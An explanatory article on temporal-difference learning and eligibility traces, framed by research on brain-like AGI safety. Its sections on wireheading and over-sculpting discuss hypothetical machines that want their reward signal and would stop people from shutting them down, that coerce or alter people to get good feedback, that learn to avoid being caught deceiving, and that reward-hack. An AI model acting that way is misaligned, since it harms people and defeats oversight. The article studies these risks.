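# Eligibility traces and the lambda parameter as a limit on how far temporal-difference credit spreads backward

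## How a brain-like learner assigns value through prediction errors

Temporal-difference (TD) learning lets a machine learn from experience how much reward to expect. Richard Sutton developed it in the 1980s, and it remains one of the central methods of reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program improves by trial and feedback instead of by copying correct answers. At each step, the learner compares its latest prediction with the previous one and corrects the earlier prediction by a fraction of the difference. Many versions also keep an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent situations, so that one error can correct several earlier predictions. The parameter lambda, a number from 0 to 1, helps set how fast that record fades. At lambda = 0, only the most recent prediction changes.

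Neuroscientists use TD learning to model how animals learn from reward, and some AI safety researchers expect engineers to one day build machines that learn the same way. A designer might want such a machine to value one chosen thing and be indifferent to the events that happened to precede it. Lowering lambda may be a simple way to achieve this, depending on what the updates do at each step.

### State, reward and value

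A state is whatever information the learner has about its situation at one time step. A reward is a number the learner receives at each step, and it is usually zero. Suppose a household robot is learning to bring a thirsty person some water. It hears the request, stands in the kitchen, then holds a full glass. When it hands over the glass, it receives a reward of 1 and the errand ends. Everything before the reward is a precursor of it, whether or not it helped, including the request, the kitchen, the full glass and the radio that happened to be playing.

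The value of a state is the learner's stored estimate of how much reward will follow. The kitchen provides no reward, but it can have a high value because reward tends to come soon after. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's contribution to that value by the discount factor, gamma, a number from 0 to 1. Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, explains that only the very next reward counts when gamma is 0, and that delay matters less as gamma rises toward 1.

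If gamma is 0.9 and the robot always completes the errand, the accurate values are 1 for the full glass, 0.9 for the kitchen and 0.81 for the request. All three are correctly positive, since reward follows each of them. Gamma is easy to confuse with lambda because both make an effect shrink with distance, but gamma helps define what the learner is trying to predict, while lambda is part of how it learns to predict it.

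### The one-step update

The robot starts with every value at zero. The simplest TD method, TD(0) or the one-step update, begins by computing a prediction error, delta (δ):

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the value of the state the robot has just left, r is the reward it received on leaving, and V(s′) is the value of the state it has entered. The method then changes one stored number:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

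The value changes by a fraction of the error, called the learning rate, alpha (α). This rule appears in *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto (2018).

Set alpha to 0.5 and keep gamma at 0.9. On the first errand the first two moves bring no reward and lead to states with no value, so their errors are zero. Handing over the glass gives δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 (the end of an errand has value 0 by definition), and the value of the full glass rises from 0 to 0.5. Nothing else changes. On the second errand the move from the kitchen to the full glass again brings no reward, but now

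δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45

and the value of the kitchen rises from 0 to 0.225. The request still has a value of zero.

The kitchen gained its value from the estimate for the full glass, which was 0.5 when the accurate value is 1. Learning one estimate from another is called bootstrapping. It converges on the correct predictions under fairly general conditions, although Barto acknowledges that it sounds unsound. He compares it to "the blind being led by the slightly less blind", because the later estimate already takes into account one more real reward, or one more real absence of reward.

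Monte Carlo methods instead wait for the final outcome. Sutton and Barto compare them with temporal-difference methods using the example of a commuter who predicts the time left on the drive home. Minutes take the place of reward, and there is no discounting. On leaving the highway, the driver expects 15 more minutes, but gets stuck behind a slow truck and takes 23. A Monte Carlo learner waits until the car is home, calculates an error of 8 minutes and, with alpha at 0.5, raises the highway-exit estimate by 4 minutes.

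TD(0) updates its estimates during the drive, before the driver gets home. Ten minutes after the exit, the driver is stuck behind the truck and expects 10 more minutes, so the error is 10 + 10 − 15 = 5, and the highway-exit estimate rises by 2.5. Ten minutes later, the driver turns into the home street with 3 minutes to go. The error is now 10 + 3 − 10 = 3, but TD(0) applies it only to the state just left, the road behind the truck. The last stretch takes the expected 3 minutes, so its error is 0.

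The sum 5 + 3 + 0 = 8 follows from a general rule. If the stored values stay fixed during the trip, the full Monte Carlo error for a state equals the sum of all the prediction errors from that state onward, each multiplied by gamma once for every step of delay. TD(0) gives a state only the first term. An eligibility trace also passes back the later terms, and lambda sets how much of each one reaches the state.

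A table with one number per state is enough for a three-step errand. Brains and large AI systems face far too many situations for that, and instead describe each one by a set of features, each with its own adjustable weight. In the simplest case the value of a situation is a weighted sum,

V(s) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where xᵢ is how active feature i is and wᵢ is its weight. Barto gives the matching one-step rule: each weight changes by alpha times delta times the activity of its feature in the state just left. Inactive features keep their weights. Suppose that "holding a full glass", "intending to bring water" and "radio playing" are all fully active as the robot hands over its first glass. With alpha at 0.1 and delta at 1, each of the three weights rises by 0.1. Nothing in the arithmetic picks out the features that mattered.

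Even this rule needs one step of memory, because the error arrives one step after the features it corrects. Barto lists as one of the method's advantages that it can learn to predict many steps ahead without any longer memory. This is a problem for a designer who hopes that a short memory will keep value from spreading backward.

### Critic and actor

To fetch something, a robot must select actions as well as make accurate predictions. The actor-critic architecture uses a critic to estimate value and an actor to select actions. Barto divides the critic into a fixed part that assigns reward by built-in rules and an adaptive part that learns values from experience. Together, these two parts produce the prediction error, which trains both the critic and the actor.

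A positive error raises the critic's value for the state just left and strengthens the actor's tendency to repeat the action just taken in that state. The actor's tendencies toward other actions stay the same. On the robot's second errand, the error of 0.45 comes when the robot fills the glass, before any reward has arrived, and the actor immediately strengthens glass-filling. The value of the full glass in effect acts as a reward. Psychologists call this secondary reinforcement, and it lets an actor that responds only to immediate signals learn to work toward distant rewards.

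A designer should care where value ends up because the learner comes to seek states that have value. If the kitchen acquires value, the actor learns to go there, whether or not the designer thinks of the kitchen as part of the goal.

### Byrnes's model of the brain

Barto was writing for neuroscientists, because the prediction error behaved much like the activity of certain dopamine neurons that Wolfram Schultz had recorded in monkeys. The neurons fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a signal came before the juice, the neurons fired at the signal instead. If the juice then failed to arrive, their activity fell below its usual level. The fit is good but imperfect. When a reward comes early, the simplest TD model predicts a dip at the usual time of the reward, but the neurons do not show one.

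Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has built a broader model around this idea. In *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, an older post that he marked in January 2023 as having important errors, he suggested that no part of the brain does TD learning. In the series of posts that replaced it, which he revised again in 2026, he instead describes the brain's value predictor as a hybrid of TD learning and supervised learning (learning in which a separate signal supplies the right answer).

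Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem takes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. Its output is useless at first, and it builds up concepts from experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely built by the genes. It contains the innate drives and issues reward, treating pain as bad and eating when hungry as good.

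Genes can't specify which neurons will come to represent cake, debt, or a friend's approval, so the Steering Subsystem has no direct access to these concepts, although it can detect sugar on the tongue. Byrnes's solution is a set of predictors, the "Thought Assessors", which take the currently active concepts as input and learn to predict the Steering Subsystem's signals. One of them predicts how good or bad things are overall, and corresponds to the critic. Others predict specific bodily responses, such as goosebumps or the release of a stress hormone. After the first bite of a new cake, the assessors associate the concept of eating it with sweetness and reward, and from then on the thought of eating it is enough to produce a favorable prediction.

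A "thought" here is whatever a person is seeing, remembering, planning or attempting at a given moment. Thoughts with high value persist and can steer action, while those with low value give way to others. Whether a plan succeeds therefore depends on the value its concepts have already acquired, which can differ from the reward the person expects on reflection. For example, Byrnes has never taken cocaine and is sure that it would cause intense feelings, but the idea of taking it leaves him mostly unmoved because his assessors have had no experience to learn from.

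Byrnes's first approximation is that whatever thought is active now gets the credit. This restates the feature rule above, since an error changes only the weights of the features that were active. He adds that once one concept predicts a reward well, the error disappears, so a second concept that would have predicted it equally well gains little or nothing. "Now" must also cover some interval of time. Suppose someone is punched in the back while thinking about last night's television. If the assessors update before attention has moved to the pain, the television show gets some of the blame. Byrnes thinks the brain mostly updates in the right order, though perhaps not perfectly.

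When the Steering Subsystem has its own evidence, such as a sweet taste, it gives that to the assessor as the correct answer. Otherwise, it mostly sends back the assessor's own latest prediction, which becomes the target for the prediction just before it. This is the same bootstrapping that TD learning uses. One difference from textbook TD learning is that value in Byrnes's account approximates the next reward signal that the Steering Subsystem issues on its own evidence, not a discounted sum of all future rewards. For an errand with one reward at the end, the two are the same apart from the discount.

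All of this is a hypothesis, and Byrnes says he has no conclusive proof. The claim that so much of the brain learns from scratch is contested. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly as a supporter, at least for the cortex. He expects strong disagreement from evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that the mind has innate modules. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* praises the model as a "remarkable synthesis", but its author had proposed something related in 2016, so the praise is more a sympathetic reader's opinion than an independent test.

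A designer can use this plan without first settling the neuroscience. In a brain-like learner, a hypothetical AI built this way, programmers write the Steering Subsystem by hand. Byrnes describes it as a slot in the source code for a reward function, and says that nobody yet knows what to put there to make the system care about people. Even a well-chosen reward function would leave a further problem, because it determines when reward arrives, but the learning rule determines which concepts gain value as a result.

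### Reach, spread and the choice of features

"How far back does credit go?" can mean several things, and the water errand gives a different answer for each.

How far credit spreads backward can mean the reach of an update, which is how many steps back a single prediction error changes stored values by some stated amount. On the robot's first errand, the reach was one step because only the full glass gained value. Lambda controls the reach directly.

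Eventual spread is how far back value has moved after many repetitions. In the example, each update reached back only one step, but the kitchen had still gained value by the end of the second errand. The request would gain value next.

How far back credit reaches also depends on which features receive the value, so counting steps can mislead. The robot's intention to bring water begins at the request and is still active when it hands over the glass. A one-step update at that moment therefore credits an intention that began at the start of the errand, even on the first attempt and without an eligibility trace. Byrnes uses persistent thoughts like this to explain how people can plan a vacation a month ahead without having taken millions of vacations before.

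## Deciding which precursors of a reward should gain value

A designer who wants to stop value from spreading too far needs to decide what the machine should and shouldn't come to value. Until that is decided, no setting of lambda is right or wrong.

Suppose a brain-like machine does office work, and someone asks it to find the mistake in a budget. The machine forms the intention to help, reads the request, works on the budget, shows the result and sees the person's reaction. When a hand-written circuit detects signs of satisfaction, such as a smile or a warm tone of voice, it issues a reward of 1. The designer wants the machine to value the person's satisfaction with the help and to be indifferent to things that merely came before it.

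Satisfaction may itself be a poor choice of concept. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes argues that a very capable machine seeking people's immediate approval would tell them what they want to hear, and that one seeking their eventual approval would brainwash them. Because these dangers come from the choice of concept, they would remain even if credit went exactly where the designer intended.

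### Four kinds of precursor

| Kind of precursor | In the budget example | Value the designer wants it to have |
|---|---|---|
| Useful means | Intending to help, reading the request, checking the figures, showing the result | Enough to get the work done, and only while it still leads to satisfied people |
| Harmless context | The desk lamp, the office, the color of the spreadsheet | None |
| Coincidences | A siren outside on the day of the first success | None |
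| Things close to the reward signal | The smile, the circuit that detects it, the reward itself | None of their own, though the smile is useful evidence |

Context is present before nearly every reward, while a coincidence precedes the reward only once or twice. Neither helps to cause the reward, but a learner corrects the value it assigned to each in a different way.

Considering only the final step of the errand, suppose that "person satisfied" and "lamp on" are both fully active whenever the reward arrives. Both weights start at zero and receive equal increases until they add up to 1, so each ends at 0.5. Valuing the lamp does little harm in itself, but satisfaction now has only half the value that the designer intended. Varied experience can correct this. If one day the lamp is on but the person is not satisfied and no reward comes, the prediction of 0.5 was too high, and with a learning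 rate of 0.1 the lamp's weight falls by 0.05.

A coincidence gains less value initially, but it can be harder to remove. Byrnes imagines winning a prize, after which his brain might credit his hard work or his lucky underwear. A weight changes only when its feature is active, so a coincidence that never recurs keeps whatever value it received. A coincidence that the learner can reproduce may be worse, because someone who wears the lucky underwear to every later competition makes it part of the context and never finds out how they would have done without it.

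Some misplaced credit comes from a memory that reaches too far back, as when a punch gives last night's television show a bad association. But another of Byrnes's examples has a different cause. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett tells of feeling butterflies in her stomach on a date and taking them for love, when she was actually coming down with the flu. The date was in progress when the feeling arrived, so a shorter trace would still have credited the date.

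Useful means are the difficult case because a designer can give them too much value or too little. Suppose the designer holds the value of every step before the person's reaction at 0 and gives a satisfied reaction its accurate value of 1. With gamma at 0.9, moving from the work to showing the result produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so the actor learns nothing about how to produce good results. Moving from showing the result to a satisfied reaction produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, so the actor does learn to show people results.

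Planning could make up part of the loss. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes suggests that a machine's abilities might suffer to some extent if its desires stopped changing. He thinks the extent depends on how much the machine relies on foresight, which can work with the desires it already has, and how much on learned habits, which need new ones.

### Means and ends

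The opposite error is to let a useful means become a goal. Someone wants a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal for what it leads to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) illustrates the difference with Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant watches. The assistant can't tell from this choice alone whether she likes vegetables or dislikes them but wants to be healthy. In the first case it should cook vegetables more often, and in the second it should look for a healthier ice cream.

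Byrnes doubts that the brain's basic algorithms distinguish means from ends. When he first owned a smartphone, he took it out to check Twitter, and only checking Twitter appealed to him. After enough repetitions, he was reaching for the phone without knowing why. Taking out the phone had acquired a value of its own, and he believes the brain computes that value in the same way as the value of an end.

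Marklund and colleagues show how much harm this can do with an imaginary world of three states. The agent begins in a common state, where the reward is 0 per step. Each time it tries to leave, it has only a small probability, ε, of reaching the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which provides a large reward, M, and sends it back to the common state.

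Let ε be 0.01 and M be 100. An agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state for every visit to the terminal goal. Its average reward is (100 − 1) / 102, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the designer mistakenly writes a reward of 5 for the instrumental goal. Under this function, staying there forever earns 5 per step, while completing the cycle earns only (5 + 100) / 102, or about 1.03. The best policy under the mistaken function is therefore to stay, which earns −1 per step under the true reward function, the worst possible result.

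The general result concerns a mistaken reward function, r̂, that mixes the true reward, r, with the value of each state under the best policy, V*. Leaving aside changes of scale and constant shifts,

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV*

where β, the degree of confusion, is above 0 and at most 1. However small β is, the policy that maximizes r̂ gets stuck at the instrumental goal if M is large enough and ε small enough. The theorem covers only this three-state world. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the agent can't often revisit the states with high reward, but can often revisit states that have high value and poor reward.

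The main concern is reward functions learned from human choices. A common method shows people pairs of short clips of behavior and assumes that they prefer the clip containing more reward. People also care about where each clip ends, because they anticipate what will follow. If they choose on that basis and the method compares single transitions from all parts of the world, then with unlimited data it learns V* plus a constant, completely confusing reward with value. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent trained on a learned reward function climbed a ladder that leads toward a key and stayed on the top rung.

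The budget machine could make the same mistake. People often smile at a promising draft because they expect the finished work to be good. If the circuit issues a reward for that smile, the reward function itself rewards a means to the finished work. The machine could then collect more reward by producing promising drafts all afternoon than by finishing the work, since a satisfied person leaves and may not return for weeks.

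Value that spreads backward from a correct reward is less dangerous than a reward for the means itself, because an ordinary TD learner can unlearn that value when the means stops leading to reward, provided it keeps learning and gamma is below 1. Suppose gamma is 0.9, showing the result has a value of 0.9, and the machine shows it again instead of finishing the errand. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09, so the value of showing results begins to fall. If the reward function instead gave a reward of 0.9 for every showing, the same repetition would push the value up toward 9.

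Parts of a brain-like learner may lack this protection. Byrnes's predictors often learn from their own latest output, which may leave no error to correct. He suggests that a fear of spiders can survive thousands of harmless encounters because the thought of a spider sets off the bodily alarm it predicts, and no other signal in the brain contradicts that prediction.

### Wanting the reward itself

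Things close to the reward signal predict it best. A machine that values smiles for their own sake might hold photographs of smiling people in front of its camera. One that values the reward signal might alter the reward circuit directly. AI researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains.

In an earlier post, *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes explains how such a desire could arise. He pictures an agent that starts with no desires and a small demon that edits its desires whenever a reward differs from what the agent expected. The demon knows nothing about the world and follows rules of thumb, such as making whatever the agent is thinking about more desirable. An agent that understands how it is built will sometimes be thinking about the reward signal when a reward arrives, and will then come to want the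 signal.

When a reward arrives, the agent will usually be thinking about other things too, such as food or friends, and these will get some of the credit. Byrnes therefore expects the agent to have a weak drive for reward, wanting more of it if other things are equal, rather than a strong drive, wanting nothing else. He considers the strong drive easy to avoid but the weak one hard to avoid. Even a weak drive worries him, because an agent planning to enjoy its own reward signal would foresee that people might shut it down and repair it, and would have a reason to stop them.

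Several things could keep the drive weak. Credit may go mainly to whatever slightly precedes an error, and the reward signal arrives too late to receive it. The order of learning also matters, because a child learns that candy predicts a certain pleasure long before learning that certain neural signals predict it equally well, and by then the credit has already gone to the candy. The brain may also be biased toward crediting simple sensory patterns over abstract ideas, though Byrnes is unsure how that works.

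These defenses protect against wanting the reward signal, but not against wanting the smile. The smile comes just before the reward, is a simple visual pattern, and may be the first thing the machine learns to associate with reward. A short trace gives the smile more credit than the long work of correcting the budget. Lowering lambda to keep credit away from distant precursors could therefore concentrate value on one of the precursors the designer least wants the machine to value.

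### How closely value should follow reward

The Thought Assessors start out making useless predictions, so a brain-like learner must move its values toward the reward function to acquire any sensible goals. Byrnes argues that it shouldn't move them all the way. Values that matched the reward function perfectly would favor wireheading, since tampering with the reward signal produces reward.

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* extends the argument to every flaw in the reward function. If human feedback produces reward, the machine can force people to give good feedback, and Byrnes imagines it kidnapping their families. If signs of happiness produce reward, it can modify people to look happier. Byrnes calls the underlying process over-sculpting, in which enough learning makes the machine's desires fit the reward function's mistakes as well as its intended content.

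An obvious remedy is to stop updating the machine's desires. Byrnes separates the algorithm that learns facts from the one that updates desires. Hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes someone's picture of the world but not their desires, while enjoying a new activity makes them want to do it again. A useful machine must keep learning facts, but a designer could set the learning rate for desires to zero after a certain date.

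Byrnes finds such a global stop too crude. Statisticians halt training early because a model often learns the simple, real pattern in its data first and the noise later. For the same method to work on desires, the machine would have to learn the intended desire before the unintended one. Byrnes doubts that "don't be misleading" is simpler than "don't get caught being misleading", and expects the machine to learn the latter first because people show annoyance when they catch a deception. In the budget example, a person who overlooks a remaining mistake smiles as warmly as one whose budget is correct. Stopping after more or fewer errands doesn't help if the machine's desires were wrong from the first errand.

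Byrnes prefers to block some updates and allow others, and gives three examples. Programmers could insert a desire by hand and prevent any other from becoming as strong. A machine might protect its own desires, much as Byrnes avoids cigarettes so that he won't come to want them. He thinks human compassion updates mainly when other people are physically present, so experiences in their absence don't teach us to stop caring about them.

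Under-sculpting, or updating a machine's desires too little, also has problems. The smaller one is path dependence, in which the final desires depend on what the machine happened to learn before the updates stopped. The larger one is that concepts such as "human flourishing" are loose bundles of associations, which change as the machine learns new facts. The desire for human flourishing then changes too, even though nobody has changed the value assigned to the concept. In a 2026 revision, Byrnes compares the reward function to a radio beacon on jagged rocks, because a boat will be wrecked if it keeps steering toward the beacon and will drift if it stops steering.

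One commenter liked the two terms but objected that they suggest a safe middle, when a machine can have both problems at once. Another thought Byrnes was too pessimistic about unfamiliar cases, since language models such as Claude Opus already reason about them sensibly using moral ideas learned from human culture. Byrnes replied that today's language models are basically fine, but he attributes this to their training on human writing and doesn't expect the most advanced AI to learn by imitation.

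The commenter who objected to the terms also disputed the example about deception, arguing that a machine hides things because hiding serves its other goals and that it need not have learned to value secrecy. If so, even perfect control over which precursors gain value would not prevent deception, because the machine could still reason its way to deception whenever it was useful.

In the exchange most relevant to precursors, another commenter argued that a machine's values, like a person's character, depend heavily on its history and not only on its reward function. Byrnes replied that learned associations generally fade when the regularity behind them ends, as when the smell of cheese no longer leads a mouse to cheese. The commenter then imagined a machine that gets a reward whenever someone is hurt, and an overseer who hurts someone each time the machine solves a sudoku. The machine would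 come to expect reward as it neared a solution, and in that environment the expectation would be correct. Byrnes's point about fading applies best to learners that keep encountering evidence that the regularity has ended. A machine that has stopped updating, or that avoids the situations that would correct it, keeps its old associations.

By July 2026, Byrnes had come to lean toward continued updating. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes a dilemma in which both choices seem unacceptable to him, but he thinks the better one is mostly to keep learning, as humans do, and to rely on the machine's own foresight to preserve the values it cares about. He also withdraws his earlier link between under-sculpting and kindness. He now says that withholding updates by itself produces phobias and risk aversion, and that kindness depends on pointing the reward function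 at the right thing. A machine built on this advice would keep learning from people's reactions for as long as it operated, giving value many opportunities to spread backward.

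## Calculating how far one update reaches at a given lambda

A single prediction error can change one stored value or hundreds. For any lambda, a designer can calculate how much of the correction goes to each earlier state.

### From the trace to the update

A learner with an eligibility trace stores one extra number, z, for each of its adjustable weights. At every step it shrinks all these numbers and then adds the gradient of the current state's value:

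z ← γλz + ∇V(s)

The gradient, ∇V(s), lists how much the value would rise for a small increase in each weight. In a table with one stored value per state, it is 1 for the current state and 0 for every other. If the value is a weighted sum of features, the gradient is the activity of each feature. The learner then moves on, computes the prediction error δ in the usual way and changes every weight, w, at once:

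w ← w + αδz

When lambda is 0, the old trace disappears at each step, which leaves the one-step update.

In the water errand, gamma was 0.9 and alpha was 0.5. If lambda is 0.5, each trace is multiplied by 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 per step. When the robot hands over the glass, the trace is 1 for the full glass, 0.45 for the kitchen and 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025 for the request. The error of 1 raises their values from 0 to 0.5, 0.225 and about 0.1, whereas the one-step update raised only the value of the full glass.

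Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, introduced this family of rules and named it TD(λ). His version had no discounting, so a prediction k steps before the latest one changed by λᵏ times as much. He acknowledged that other weightings might suit particular applications. Exponential fading is partly a computational convenience, with the important advantage that a learner can keep a running total instead of remembering each past state separately.

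### The same rule seen from one state

In the backward view of TD(λ), the trace works backward from an error to the states before it. The forward view starts from one state and describes the target its value moves toward.

The forward view starts with the n-step return, which adds up the next n rewards and then relies on a stored estimate for the rest:

Gₙ = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(sₙ)

Here r₁ is the first reward after the state, and sₙ is the state n steps later. TD(0) uses G₁ as its target, while a Monte Carlo method uses the full return to the end of the episode. The lambda-return, L, is a weighted average of all of them:

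L = (1 − λ)(G₁ + λG₂ + λ²G₃ + …)

The weights add up to 1. Lecture slides titled *Eligibility Traces* show that when an episode ends, every longer return equals the full return, so the full return takes all the remaining weight. For the request in the water errand, with lambda at 0.5, the weights are 0.5 on G₁, 0.25 on G₂ and 0.25 on the full return. On the first errand these returns are 0, 0 and 0.81, so the lambda-return is 0.25 × 0.81 = 0.2025. Moving the value halfway to the lambda-return gives about 0.1, which matches the result from the trace.

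The match follows because the sum rule from the commuting example also holds for n-step returns. With fixed stored values,

Gₙ − V(s) = δ₁ + γδ₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹δₙ

The error δₖ appears in every return that is at least k steps long. The weights on those returns add up to λᵏ⁻¹, so

L − V(s) = δ₁ + γλδ₂ + (γλ)²δ₃ + …

Each state receives every later error, multiplied by γλ for each step of delay. Summing these corrections over all states and grouping them by error instead of by state produces the trace. *Forethought and Hindsight in Credit Assignment* (2020) sets out this regrouping for lambda = 1.

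The forward and backward views give exactly the same total change if the weights stay fixed until the episode ends. Ordinary TD(λ) updates its weights during the episode, so later errors depend on values that earlier errors have already changed. This makes the two totals differ, though only slightly when alpha is small. *True Online Temporal-Difference Learning* (van Seijen, Mahmood and colleagues, 2015) describes a modified rule that removes this difference. At every step, the rule exactly matches a forward view that uses only the data received so far.

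### Staying in one state or returning to it

The trace above is an accumulating trace, which adds 1 each time the learner visits a state, even if the last visit was a moment ago. A replacing trace resets to 1 at each visit, so it never exceeds 1. The true online method uses a dutch trace, which falls between the two.

| Type of trace | New trace for the state the learner is visiting |
|---|---|
| Accumulating | γλz + 1 |
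| Dutch | (1 − α)γλz + 1 |
| Replacing | 1 |

These formulas apply when values are stored in a table. Suppose the robot waits in the kitchen for ten steps before it fills the glass, with gamma at 0.99, lambda at 0.9 and alpha at 0.1. When it hands over the glass, the trace for the full glass is 1. The trace for the kitchen is 5.6 with accumulating traces, 4.0 with dutch traces and 0.89 with replacing traces. With accumulating traces, the kitchen's value therefore changes more than five times as much as the full glass's value, even though the kitchen is further from the reward.

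Long waits can also make learning unstable. If alpha were 0.5, the accumulating trace would raise the kitchen's value from 0 to 2.8, though no state on this errand is worth more than 1. van Seijen and colleagues warn that combining a large lambda with a large alpha can easily make the values grow without limit, even on simple tasks. Replacing traces are more robust, but the standard version assumes features that are either on or off. A neural network's gradients vary in size, and the deep-learning systems discussed below use accumulating traces.

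### The reach of one error

Suppose the learner visits each state once. Counting the state it has just left as one step back, a state k steps back receives

(γλ)ᵏ⁻¹

of the full update, αδ. The table uses a gamma of 0.99. Its last column adds up the credit of all earlier states after a long episode, as a multiple of what the last state receives.

| Lambda | Share received ten steps back | Furthest step back that receives at least 1% | Total credit of all earlier states |
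|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 7 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 12% | 20 | 3.8 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 40 | 8.2 |
| 0.95 | 58% | 76 | 16 |
| 1 | 91% | 459 | 99 |

Changing lambda affects the reach most when lambda is near 1. Raising lambda from 0 to 0.5 adds six steps to the 1% reach, while raising it from 0.95 to 1 adds 383. When lambda is 1, credit fades only because gamma is below 1.

The 1% threshold is arbitrary and is measured relative to the size of the update. One percent of an error of 100 changes a value as much as the whole of an error of 1. Negative errors reach as far back as positive ones, so a disappointing reaction lowers the values of earlier states in the same proportions.

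For features that stay active, the last column matters more than the 1% reach. In the budget example, the desk lamp is on throughout the work, but the person's satisfaction appears only in the final step. With lambda at 0.9 and an accumulating trace, the lamp's trace approaches 9.2, while the trace for satisfaction is 1. One reward would therefore add about nine times as much weight to the lamp as to satisfaction. Setting lambda to 0 removes this advantage, but the lamp still gains as much weight as satisfaction.

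Two common engineering choices can change how far an update reaches without changing lambda. One is to give each weight its own learning rate and adjust it during training. Elelimy and White (2026), in *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved that these learning rates must go inside the trace to preserve the match with the forward view. If the learner applies them afterward, an earlier state's correction depends on the learning rate when the error occurs, not the rate when the learner visited that state. Adam, one of the most common methods for adjusting learning rates, has no exact backward version because its rates in the forward view depend on errors that have not yet happened.

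A more extreme case is the optimizer in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues, 2024), which is meant to keep a network stable. It divides each weight's proposed change by the largest change recently proposed for that weight. In a table of values that all start at zero, the first reward would then move a state with a trace of 0.01 almost as far as a state with a trace of 1. The effect would be harder to predict in a neural network, where many states share each weight, but a designer could not calculate the reach from lambda alone.

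The other choice is to reset the trace. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) describes a learner that sets its trace to zero between episodes and whenever it explores, meaning it takes an action other than the one with the highest estimated value. An error then can't reach back past the latest exploratory action. Elsayed and colleagues use the same reset in their game-playing learner, which chooses all its actions at random at the start of training and 1% of them at the end. Early in training, its trace therefore rarely lasts more than a few steps, whatever lambda is.

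### A ten-step chain

In this example, a chain of ten states ends in a reward of 1, with gamma at 0.99, alpha at 0.5 and all values starting at zero. On the first trial, the only nonzero temporal-difference error is 1, and it occurs when the agent leaves the last state.

| Steps before the reward | Value at lambda 0 | Value at lambda 0.9 | Value at lambda 1 | Accurate value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
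| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.446 | 0.495 | 0.990 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.315 | 0.480 | 0.961 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.177 | 0.457 | 0.914 |

With lambda at 1, every state's value moves halfway to its accurate value in one trial. With lambda at 0.9, the value of the first state in the chain moves about a fifth of the way. With lambda at 0, the values of nine of the ten states don't change in one trial, although they would over repeated trials.

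This delay can be useful because it keeps a one-time coincidence well before the first reward from receiving credit. Suppose a siren sounds five steps before the first reward and is never heard again. If the learner has a feature for the siren, a lambda of 0.9 gives that feature a permanent weight of 0.315, while a lambda of 0 leaves it at zero. A short trace doesn't help if the siren sounds during the last step, because the siren then receives full credit at every lambda.

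### Converting steps to seconds

A reach of 40 steps could last less than a second or more than a month, depending on the length of a step. To compare two learners, a designer can convert the fade into a time constant, the time a trace takes to fall to about 37% of its starting size:

γλ = exp(−step length / time constant)

With gamma at 0.99 and lambda at 0.9, γλ is 0.891. If each step lasts one second, the time constant is 8.7 seconds and credit falls to 1% in about 40 seconds. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, these times shrink to 0.87 seconds and about 4 seconds. A time constant of 10 seconds requires a γλ of 0.905 with one-second steps, 0.990 with steps of a tenth of a second and 0.999 with steps of a hundredth.

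Gamma needs the same adjustment. A discount of 0.99 per second becomes about 0.999 per tenth of a second, so the second of these settings needs a lambda of about 0.991. An engineer who speeds up a machine's updates tenfold but leaves lambda at 0.9 unintentionally shortens the time its trace covers.

Elsayed and colleagues use a lambda of 0.8 and a gamma of 0.99 for Atari games. With these values, the credit from one update falls below 1% of its initial size after 20 steps. Their learner chooses an action every four frames, so 20 steps cover about 1.3 seconds of play at the usual 60 frames per second.

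When lambda is 0, an update reaches back only one step, so the time it covers depends on how long that step is. The office machine's last step might include both the finished budget and the smile if it updates once every ten seconds, but only the smile if it updates ten times per second. In a brain-like learner, a step could also be one thought, and thoughts vary in length. A trace that fades once per thought would cover less time when the learner thinks quickly.

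### Cutting credit off sharply

An n-step return is an alternative that avoids the long tail of an exponential trace. With n at 10 and gamma at 0.99, the tenth state back receives 91% of the full update and the eleventh receives nothing. With an exponential trace at the same gamma and lambda at 0.9, those states receive 35% and 32%.

Daley, Machado and White (2024), in *Demystifying the Recency Heuristic in Temporal-Difference Learning*, compare such rules by their contraction modulus, an upper limit on the fraction of the largest error in the stored values that can remain after the learner moves every value fully to its average target. At a gamma of 0.99, the modulus is 0.99 for one-step updates, 0.908 for a lambda of 0.9 and 0.904 for a ten-step return. By this measure, a strict limit of ten steps guarantees about as much progress as a lambda of 0.9, whose trace takes 40 steps to fall to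 1%.

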